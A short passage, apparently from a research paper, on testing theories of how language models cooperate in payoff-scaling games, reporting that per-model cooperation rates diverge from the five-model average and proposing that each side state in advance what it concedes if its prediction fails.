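Tests of these predictions should score each language model separately, because a theory could match the average well and be wrong about every model. In the payoff-scaling experiment, the average cooperation rate of the five models varied by 15 percentage points across scales, while Grok's varied by 64. In six of the ten pairs of models, the two cooperation rates tended to move in opposite directions as the scale changed.

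Finally, each side has to write down what it will give up if it loses. In the worked test, a defender of b = 1 and g = 2 might agree to drop the fixed weights and not propose a new norm for that game if friends still cooperate more than 45 percent of the time after the payoffs triple.
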